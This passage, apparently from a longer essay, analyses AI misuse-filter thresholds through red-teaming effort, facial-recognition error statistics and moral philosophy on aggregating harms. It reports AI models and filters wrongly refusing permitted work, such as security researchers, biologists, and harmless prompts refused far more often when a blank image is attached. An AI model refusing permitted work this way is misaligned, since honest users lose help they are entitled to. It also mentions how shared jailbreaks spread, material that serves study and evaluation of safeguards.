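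A hazard rate, the number of successes per hour of attack, can replace the miss rate in a calculation of expected harm. Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ without getting all eight answers. The upper limit for zero events also applies to hours, so the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,700, or about one success every 570 hours. If that rate stayed constant, an attacker who gave up after 40 hours would succeed at most 7% of the time. A company that expected 100 such attackers a year would plan for up to seven successes and could multiply that number by the harm from each. It would no longer need to know what share of all requests is harmful.

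Effort is a poor measure of how hard a filter is to break when attempts are easy to make. Suppose testers find 5 vulnerabilities in 500,000 queries, or 0.01 per thousand. If they had also sent 500,000 variations that had no chance of working, the rate would have halved without any change to the filter. Counting hours has the same problem, because an attacker with good automated tools gets more done in an hour than a person typing does in a week. A figure for effort therefore needs a description of the attackers and their tools.

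Shared discoveries are a bigger problem. A jailbreak that takes one skilled person 570 hours to find takes the next person a minute to use once somebody posts it online. The 100 attackers in the example are then no longer independent, and one success could become 100 within a day. The harm depends largely on how soon the company notices and blocks the technique, which a test of the filter alone can't measure.

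## Who bears each kind of error

Error rates measure how often a system goes wrong, but not who bears the consequences. With a phone's fingerprint lock, the owner bears them for both kinds of error. After a false reject, they spend a few seconds typing a passcode, while a false accept lets a thief read their messages. They have reason to put up with false rejects because the lock protects them, and they can turn it off if they decide it isn't worth the trouble.

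Refused AI users get much less protection in return. If a filter blocks a nursing student's question about overdoses, the student loses the answer, and the filter protects strangers whom somebody else might have poisoned. The student does benefit from protection against a pandemic, but shares that benefit with about eight billion people.

The developer sets the threshold but bears only part of the harm from either error. Refusals may lose it customers, and misuse may bring lawsuits, bad publicity or government action. A developer that counted only its own losses would still choose the right threshold if it bore the same share of both harms. In the worked example, the best likelihood-ratio threshold is 10. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm from refusals but a hundredth of the harm from misuse will act as if a missed misuse were 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal, instead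 of 10,000 times. It will set the threshold at 100 and miss 51% of misuse instead of 23%. If the shares are reversed, it will set the threshold at 1 and refuse 6.7% of harmless requests instead of 1.2%.

It isn't obvious whether real developers lean towards being too lenient or too strict. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of the loss from a trillion-dollar disaster, which pushes it to be too lenient. But a harmless bypass took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, while a scientist who loses an afternoon to refusals may keep paying the same subscription, and those incentives push a developer to be too strict.

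The people who suffer from either kind of error have little say. The communities most affected by AI harms lack ways to participate, which *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's significant gaps.

### Searching a crowd for wanted people

Searching a crowd for wanted people is much closer to misuse filtering than unlocking a phone is. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment, describes how London's police do this with live facial recognition. Officers load pictures of the people they want into a watchlist. Cameras film passers-by, and software scores each face for similarity to those on the list. A score above a preset threshold produces an alert, and trained officers then compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person. The overwhelming majority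 of people scanned are not suspected of anything.

| | Phone lock | Watchlist search | Misuse filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system looks for | its owner | a few wanted people | a few harmful requests |
| Who suffers if it wrongly stops someone | the owner | a bystander | an honest user |
| Who suffers if it wrongly lets someone through | the owner | possible victims of crime | possible victims of misuse |
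| Who sets the threshold | the manufacturer | the police | the AI developer |

A false match on a phone harms the owner by letting a stranger in, but in a watchlist search it harms an innocent passer-by by sending police to them. Raising the threshold makes a watchlist search flag fewer people, just as it makes a misuse filter flag fewer requests.

London's police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests following the deployments, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The system produced 10 false alerts. Officers left four of the misidentified people alone, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. The London Assembly's motion *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports 12 false alerts for the calendar year 2025.

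This is roughly one arrest per 3,100 faces and one false alert per 300,000. The false-alert rate is far below the base rate of wanted people, so most alerts are correct. By contrast, most flags from misuse filters are probably wrong.

The false-alert rate also depends on the total used to calculate it. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the rate as 0.0003% of faces. South East Londoner reports that the rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, which only makes sense as a share of alerts.

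A low false-alert rate doesn't make a search worthwhile if there is nobody to find. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that railway police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition (LFR). The scans produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. At the arrest rate in the London figures, the police would have made about 160 arrests.

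### The threshold in London

Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested the police facial recognition software in 2022. Testers sent volunteers through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. They kept the volunteers off the real watchlists and later ran the recorded video against test watchlists (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

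At the software's default threshold of 0.6, with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the system identified 89% of the volunteers on the list and produced a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 other people. Cutting the list to 1,000 faces reduced false alerts to about 1 in 60,000, because each passer-by was compared with fewer faces. The number of topics a misuse filter covers is a setting similar to watchlist size.

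According to ID Tech Wire's report on the study, London's police used a threshold of 0.6. At a false-alert rate of 1 in 6,000, scanning three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts, fifty times the number the force reported. A stricter threshold is a likely explanation, though shorter watchlists or better software could also account for some of the gap. The force's statement gives the number of false alerts, but not the threshold or the share of wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

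Most of the ten people lost very little time, but the average of a few minutes doesn't show how bad the worst cases can be. In February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still made Thompson prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The police bore part of the burden only after he sued and received a settlement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States from mistaken face matches by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was detained for 11 hours while eight months pregnant.

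The Court of Appeal had earlier called the effect on someone who is scanned but not stopped negligible, and held that the number of other people affected did not make it more serious. This way of counting small harms is disputed.

### People whom a system often gets wrong

Biometric errors fall more heavily on some people than others, whereas arguments for keeping wrongful refusals rare usually assume that many ordinary users each face the same small risk. In 1998, George Doddington and colleagues studied speakers in one of NIST's evaluations and sorted them into four types named after animals. Sheep are the majority, and the system recognises them easily. Goats are people it often fails to recognise, and they suffer a large share of the false rejects. Lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at passing for other people. A system with a 1% false-reject rate may reject a goat several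 times a week while hardly ever rejecting a sheep.

Error rates can also differ by demographic group. In 2019, NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. False non-match rates differed much less, usually by a factor of less than three. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data accounts for much of the difference between groups.

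In the London test, the racial imbalance in false alerts depended on the threshold. Mansfield found no false alerts at 0.64 or above, even with 178,000 faces on the watchlist. One volunteer triggered all the false alerts at 0.62, and seven volunteers triggered them at 0.60. There were more at 0.58 and 0.56, where Black volunteers had significantly more than Asian or white volunteers. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. There was no significant imbalance at 0.60, but seven people are too few to reveal anything but an extreme difference.

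Eight of the ten people whom London's system wrongly flagged were Black. The police replied that the sample was very small and that no imbalance was statistically significant. But if 40% of the crowd had been Black and ethnicity made no difference, eight or more of ten false alerts would have involved Black people only about 1% of the time. That chance rises above 5% only if nearly half the crowd was Black, and in the 2021 census 13.5% of London's population was. The police use the cameras in crime hotspots, where the crowd may be different, but their claim about significance is hard to accept without figures for who walked past.

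The makeup of the watchlist, as well as the algorithm, may contribute to racial differences in false matches. People mostly resemble others of the same ethnicity, so a watchlist with many Black faces gives each Black passer-by more chances of a false match, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

British police have also moved a threshold in the direction that suited them. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe a different system, which compares a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that it more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost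 leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested this system. DIGIT gives the system's false-positive rates as 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects, so the rate for Black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects. The police can say that some of the lost leads were correct, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knows how many innocent people they had questioned. Complaints to police chiefs came mostly from officers, who notice when they stop getting leads, while a person questioned by mistake may never learn that software suggested their name. The government has since asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

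### Whose requests get refused

Wrongful refusals by misuse filters also cluster, mainly by topic. At launch, a biologist could hardly have avoided Fable 5's filters, even though an average user might rarely have noticed them.

Security researchers complained at once. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Palmiotti's work resembles the misuse the filter is meant to catch, so some of her requests may have been dual-use. Suiche's example is a clearer error because Anthropic later classed secure coding as benign.

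Constantin writes that Fable 5's overblocking in biology became a running joke, and one observer quipped that it "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users in general made these complaints, but professional biologists have a more lasting one, because Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for their research even after the August changes.

Complaints show that these groups are refused, but not how often. A controlled experiment on models' own refusals, with no separate filter, gives better evidence of how uneven refusals can be. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent each model the same text twice, once alone and once with a blank white image. The image was identical for every prompt, so it carried no information about any particular request.

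The study used 100 neutral instructions, 100 borderline prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and 100 harmful prompts. The table's last column gives the break-even cost ratio, which is how many times worse a harmful answer must be than a wrongful refusal for the added caution to be worthwhile. Its three figures assume that 10%, 1% and 0.1% of requests are harmful, respectively.

| Model | Neutral prompts refused, without → with image | Borderline prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Break-even cost ratio |
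|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% | 26 / 280 / 2,800 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% | 61 / 670 / 6,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% | 34 / 380 / 3,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% | – |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the image raised the rate of wrongful refusals by 51 percentage points and lowered the rate of harmful answers by 18 points. If 1% of requests are harmful, there are 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, so the image would cause about 280 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevented (99 × 51 ÷ 18). The ratios are rough because they are based on 18, 5 and 6 prevented answers, and the 5 for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance.

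The first borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 prompts from each of ten topics. Refusals rose in every topic for every model, by an average of 35 to 52 percentage points. The worst-affected topic differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from refusing 7% of harmless prompts about deception to 87%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had its largest rise, 57 points, on sexual topics. People who ask about one sensitive subject can therefore be affected much more than average, and which people are most affected can depend on the model.

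The break-even ratios apply to borderline traffic, where harmful requests are much more common than in traffic as a whole. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, that 1% of requests are borderline, and that all the harmful ones are among them. Then 0.1% of borderline requests are harmful, and the first two models need a ratio of 2,800 or 6,800. A company that used the worked example's ratio of 10,000 would accept the extra refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused more neutral prompts, which would raise its ratio to over 200,000. (A test of 100 neutral prompts could easily miss a rise of a percentage point or two in the other models, and at this volume such a rise would matter a great deal.)

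Even if the extra caution were worthwhile overall, there would be no good reason to impose it on people who happen to attach an image. Zhang and colleagues accept that people may attach images more often in risky situations, but a policy based on that should treat all uninformative images alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only about a quarter of the effect. The study didn't include ordinary photographs. The increase in refusals was absent in some models and reversed in others. On Pixtral 12B, an open-weight model, the blank image raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 48% to 81%.

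### What an average rate hides

Suppose a million people each send 20 requests a day, and a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, or 10,000 a day. If these refusals fall on users at random, each person gets one about every 100 days on average, and about three-quarters of users get none in a given month. If they all fall on the same 1% of users, each of those 10,000 people gets an average of one a day, and the other 990,000 get none.

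The company would publish the same 0.05% refusal rate whether refusals were spread evenly across users or all fell on 1% of them. If they all fell on that 1%, those users would have 5% of their requests refused, a hundred times the published rate. The actual distribution is probably between these extremes. If half the refusals were spread evenly and half fell on the 1%, those users would be refused about every two days and everyone else every 200 days.

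Whether clustering makes the total harm worse depends on how people respond. A security engineer who is interrupted every day may give up on the model for security work, which does more harm than interrupting 365 people once each when they could rephrase their questions. But someone who expects refusals can arrange another tool in advance, unlike a person who is refused for the first time in an emergency. Clustering also makes the problem easier to fix, since the company can look for a few affected groups instead of improving the filter for everybody.

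A company that reports an average refusal rate should also report how refusals are distributed. Two useful figures are the share of users whom the filter refuses at least once a week and the share of all refusals that fall on the most affected 1% of users. The company can calculate both from ordinary logs if it treats flags as a rough stand-in for wrongful refusals, though some of the most affected accounts will belong to attackers. Refusal rates by topic and profession would help outsiders more, but they take more work because the company has to learn users' professions.

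The laboratory's test in London is a template for that work. A tester could recruit nurses, security engineers and virologists, have them use the AI model for their normal work, and publish the refusal rate for each group at several thresholds. The groups that are refused most often need the fewest requests to measure. By the rule of 30, measuring a refusal rate of 5% takes 600 harmless requests, compared with 60,000 for a rate of 0.05%, though the requests should come from many different people.

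### Separate thresholds for topics and groups

If one group's refusal rate is much higher than the average, a company could give that group its own threshold, and the cost-based rule often supports doing so. Suppose that harmless security questions in the worked example resemble attacks, so their scores average 1 instead of 0, while harmful ones still average 3.

| Threshold for security questions | Wrongful refusals | Missed misuse |
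|---|---|---|
| 2.27, the same as for everyone else | 10% | 23% |
| 3.15, the best if misuse is as rare as elsewhere (1 in 100,000) | 1.6% | 56% |
| 2.00, the best if misuse is ten times as common | 16% | 16% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the common threshold would do more harm among security questions than no filter. In ordinary traffic, a harmful request is ten times as likely as a harmless one to score 2.27, but in security traffic it is less than twice as likely. The filter counts the way security people normally write as evidence against them. A looser threshold corrects this but lets through more than half the misuse. A better filter for security questions would be preferable if the company can build one.

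The last row is worse for security engineers. If attackers concentrate on their subject, the same rule calls for a stricter threshold, which refuses more honest people because of what others ask. Few people would think it fair to refuse someone 16% of the time for that reason, even if it minimised total harm. The company can reduce the problem by limiting refusals on each topic or by giving professionals verified access, but the limit will let more misuse through.

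Attackers can also exploit differences in threshold between topics. If questions about chemistry homework face a looser threshold than questions about toxicology, an attacker will pose as a student. The company should test each threshold against attacks disguised as questions on the topic it covers, and it shouldn't set a much looser threshold for a topic that is easy to fake.

Thresholds based on ethnicity or nationality are much harder to defend than thresholds based on topic. Police could equalise false alerts between ethnic groups by requiring a closer match for Black faces. But the software would have to guess the ethnicity of everyone who walked past, and police would miss more of the wanted people in that group, whose victims may well live nearby. A common threshold high enough to make false alerts rare for everyone avoids both problems, but police would find fewer wanted people. For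 a misuse filter, the same calculation that supports a stricter threshold for a risky topic would support one for users from a country with more known attackers. But users can't change where they were born, while they can usually rephrase a question or ask about something else.

A company could also adjust the threshold for each user, much as a phone owner whose finger scans badly can enrol another one. If reviewers find that an account's last twenty flags were all mistaken, the filter could require a higher score before it blocks that account again. This helps the goats, the users who are wrongly refused most often, without asking which group they belong to. An attacker could build up a harmless history first or buy an account that has one, so the adjustment should be small for subjects in which a single answer could do great harm. Virologists, who are among the people the filters refuse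 most, would therefore gain least.

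## Whether many small refusals can outweigh one grave harm

The expected-cost formula multiplies the number of wrongful refusals by the harm of one, so the total is the same whether a million refusals fall on one person or on a million people. If each refusal wastes ten seconds, the total is about 2,800 hours. One person would lose well over a year of full-time work, while a million people would each lose ten seconds and forget it by the evening. Most people would call the loss to one person much worse.

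The formula can account for that reaction if refusals do more harm when they happen repeatedly to the same person, who may lose a job as well as time. A company can first work out the whole harm to each person, including knock-on effects, and then add up the results. After that, the number of people who share the total harm matters only if adding harms across people is a mistake. Philosophers call the question of whether it is a mistake the problem of aggregation. If it is, a cost ratio of 10,000 to 1 makes no sense, because no number of small refusals would equal one grave harm.

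### From headaches to a death

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough mild headaches are worse than one premature death, which is the least attractive form of the view that small harms add up. The argument starts from the claim that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If every step holds, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then one death is better than enough headaches. The chain can extend to small refusals, since few people think one mild headache is worse than having to reword any number of refused questions.

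Anyone who denies that enough small harms can outweigh one grave harm, but accepts that "better than" is transitive, has to find a step in the argument where one injury is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. The most likely step is the one from death to severe mutilation, but if the argument fails there, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

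The main objection to letting many small harms outweigh one grave harm is that few people seem to accept it. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Only about 5% thought that sparing enough people a day's mild headache could take priority over saving a life. One reason for this intuition is that nobody suffers the combined pain. As C. S. Lewis pointed out, if two people in a room have toothaches, nobody in the room has twice the pain.

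Norcross replies that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year but slow journeys, and few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross considers eight possible differences between this case and killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects them all. He argues, for example, that it doesn't matter that nobody knows in advance whom the faster traffic will kill, because a governor who bombs a city does no less wrong by not knowing who is alive there. Some victims also never accepted the risk, such as children and people who only breathe the exhaust. And the distinction between killing and letting die would separate the two cases only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die, including everybody on Earth.

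A looser misuse filter is much more like the higher speed limit than like the killing. The developer kills nobody, can't identify who will be hurt, and saves many people a little trouble. The reasoning that would justify a lower speed limit and a stricter filter would also count against limits of 40 and 30 miles per hour, and against having private cars at all, and few people will accept that conclusion.

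### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case against adding up many small harms to outweigh a grave one. Equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, and no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

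In the case of an AI filter, the victim of a poisoning takes Jones's place and the refused users take the viewers'. Having to spend ten seconds rewording a request is an even weaker objection than missing fifteen minutes of football, so a false accept in effect counts infinitely more than a false reject. The company should therefore keep lowering the threshold as long as doing so catches any more misuse, until a refusal seriously harms someone.

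Comparing harms only one person at a time also has implausible results. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that it forbids preferring to spare a million people one broken leg each over sparing one person two broken legs. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that the alternatives to adding up harms work only for a few unusual cases. Nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so if these principles covered ordinary conduct, they would forbid nearly all of it, from releasing an AI model to selling a ladder.

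Contractualists have two replies. They can judge the risk each person runs instead of the death that eventually results, which changes the answer a great deal. They can also let numbers count when the harms on the two sides are close enough in seriousness, as Scanlon does in a passage quoted in *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017).

### Counting only the serious refusals

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) develops the second reply into a rule known as limited aggregation. Each person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count. In the online survey, 64% of people gave answers that fit only this view. They answered that preventing enough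 cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a life, but that preventing any number of headaches could not.

Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking whether a person could permissibly put their own claim ahead of a stranger's more serious one. Someone who needs their money to avoid paraplegia may spend it on that rather than on treating a stranger's fatal illness, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

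Most wrongful refusals fail this test when a life is at stake. Having to reword a question is too small a harm to count, and so is a virologist's loss of an afternoon, though that loss is much larger. A refused medical question may pass. Suppose a toddler has swallowed some tablets, and a parent asks a model what dose is dangerous and is refused. The refusal counts if the parent gives up and the child suffers liver failure, but not if the parent calls a poison line and loses only a few minutes. A blocked security repair counts if it leaves a hospital's computers down and patients come to serious harm.

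A company that accepts limited aggregation therefore needs to know how much of the total harm from refusals comes from the few serious ones, rather than the average harm of a refusal. In the worked example, the best likelihood-ratio threshold is 10 when all refusals count. If serious refusals account for half of the harm, ignoring the rest lowers the threshold to 5, and the filter refuses 2.1% of harmless requests instead of 1.2%. If they account for only 1% of the harm, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the filter refuses 23% of harmless requests.

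Tomlin raises the most damaging objection, which concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths, as refused users do. Suppose that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and that mild impairments don't count against death. A thousand people facing mild impairment should then take priority over 50 facing severe impairment. Suppose a dying person then joins the thousand. If a claim counts only when it is close in strength to the strongest claim on either side, the thousand mild claims no longer count, and the 50 outweigh the one death, so the thousand lose priority because someone with a stronger claim joined them.

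Comparing each claim only with those on the other side avoids that result, but it means that adding enough identical people to both sides can reverse the decision. Suppose one group contains a dying person and the other contains ten people facing severe impairment, and equal numbers of people with mild impairments join both. The mild claims count in the first group, because they compete with severe impairment, but not in the second, where they compete with death.

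Voorhoeve's original article set mixed groups aside for simplicity, so it doesn't cover a company whose refused users lose anything from a few seconds to, very occasionally, a life. But the two versions agree whenever each side includes somebody who would die, because everyone's loss is then compared with death. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for cyberattacks that cost money than for pandemics.

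### A small risk spread over everyone

In these cases somebody is certain to die or be injured, whereas loosening a filter adds only a chance of grave harm, usually a tiny one for any particular person. The answer then depends on whether we judge each person's claim before the outcome is known, when everybody faces a small risk, or afterwards, when some people have died.

Johann Frick's work on contractualism and social risk argues for judging claims beforehand. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die if everyone gets it. If we judge claims afterwards, the first vaccine is right, because a dead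 child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. If we judge them beforehand, the second is better for every child. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first, so any parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second. Scanlon originally judged claims afterwards but has since changed his position and credited Frick.

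Misuse filters guard against dangers that differ greatly in likelihood and scale. Suppose a looser filter either leads to five extra, unrelated poisonings a year or adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills eight million people.

| | Expected deaths | Chance that anybody dies | Added risk to each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonings | 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Pandemic | 80 | 0.001% | 1 in 100 million |

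Adding up the harms makes the pandemic sixteen times as bad as the poisonings. Judged beforehand, however, each person's claim is tiny in both cases. Francis gives the risk of a fatal injury in the United States as roughly one for every ten million car trips. The pandemic risk to each person is about a tenth of that, or one in 100 million. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death would pay ten cents to avoid this one, which is the value of ten seconds at $36 an hour. A trivial refusal therefore gives a person about as strong a claim as the pandemic risk does. A virologist who loses an afternoon has a far stronger claim than either. If the strongest single claim decides, the virologist's claim defeats a danger that would kill 80 people on average, so a theory designed to stop convenience from outweighing lives favours the looser filter.

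Frick accepts that judging beforehand can go too far. In another of his examples, rescuing one trapped miner uses up money that would have cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of the mine's future workers from 3% to 1%. With 100 workers, the safety work would save two lives on average, but he would still rescue the trapped man. With 1,000 workers, it would save twenty, and he thinks concern for overall well-being should then prevail. Rüger calls this ad hoc and adds that judging beforehand makes too much depend on ignorance. It can require sacrificing one hostage to spare 25 others a slight disfigurement if nobody knows which hostage will die, but forbid the same sacrifice once the victim's name is known.

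Judging claims after the outcome works well for the poisonings, because somebody will almost certainly die and that person's claim is strong enough to exclude the claims of people who have to reword their questions. It works badly for the pandemic. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) shows why with a similar case, in which a philanthropist can either treat ten dying patients or pay for AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average, but there is no outcome in which 50 people die, because the risks are linked. Either all 100 million die or, almost certainly, nobody does. Each potential victim's claim has to be heavily discounted because the research changes that person's risk so little. Curran concludes that opponents of adding claims together should treat the ten patients, whether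 they judge claims before or after the outcome.

For filters, this means that someone who judges afterwards should worry more about five scattered poisonings than about a pandemic risk with sixteen times as many expected deaths. That is hard to accept, and Anthropic and OpenAI explain their strictest filters with the opposite reasoning.

Francis proposes to solve this problem by separating two things a strong claim can do. It can count alongside other strong claims, and it can exclude weak claims from the count. On this view, a small risk of death always counts, because death is what the person would suffer if things went badly. But it can't exclude other people's minor complaints, because the risk is so small. If it could, nobody could justify driving to the pharmacy for aspirin, since driving puts other people at a small risk of death.

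Applied to a filter, this approach counts nearly everything. The pandemic risk counts because it is a risk of death. The reworded questions count because no particular person faces more than a tiny risk. The company then has to add them all up, which leads back to the expected-cost formula without accepting that headaches can outweigh a certain death. The result differs from plain adding only where a particular person is very likely to suffer grave harm, such as a stalker's named target or a refused user in a medical emergency.

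Critics say it is bizarre to hold that no number of migraines can outweigh grave harm to one named person, but that enough of them can when the victim is an unknown member of a large population. Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that the factories should close. This is the same argument as the one about speed limits, and it seems right. It also fits filters much better than the transmitter-room case, where everyone can see who is getting the shocks.

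### Ten guilty people and one innocent

Criminal law weighs its two errors the other way round from most misuse filters. William Blackstone, an English jurist, wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose a wrongful acquittal costs 1 unit and a wrongful conviction 10, and let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average and acquitting costs *p*, so a court should convict only if

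*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 10/11

which is about 91%, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for blocking a request in the worked example. A filter that followed Blackstone's ratio on the same traffic would need a likelihood ratio of about a million. It would catch roughly 1 harmful request in 1,000, so the company might as well switch it off.

Refusing an honest user is somewhat like punishing an innocent person, because the user bears a burden for other people's safety, on a suspicion that is usually false, and gets no hearing. But a wrongful conviction can take away years of someone's life and brand them a criminal, while a refused user often needs only to rephrase the question or accept an answer from a weaker model. A court also rules on a crime that has already happened, while a filter may be able to prevent one. A refusal is closer to a bag search at an airport, which nobody expects to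 require a 91% chance of finding a weapon.

Blackstone's ratio supports a strict filter once we account for how small a burden each refusal is. If a wrongful conviction for burglary puts an innocent person in prison for a year, then by his ratio letting a burglar go is a tenth as bad, or about as bad as five weeks in prison. Even if a second in prison were only as bad as a second spent rewording a question, five weeks there would equal about 315,000 ten-second refusals. Prison is much worse, so the real number would be higher. This calculation adds up seconds across people, which Scanlon would reject, but his view would give the refusals even less weight.

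Blackstone's ratio applies better to what a company does after a flag. Banning an account or reporting its owner to the police is much more like punishment than refusing a request is, especially if the person depends on the model for work. If only 1 flag in 381 is correct, as with the 0.38% filter, the company would need further evidence about 3,800 times as likely to come from a guilty user as from an innocent one to raise the odds of guilt to Blackstone's 10 to 1. A company can therefore reasonably refuse a request when the chance of misuse is 1 in 10,000 and still need something close to proof before it bans the user.
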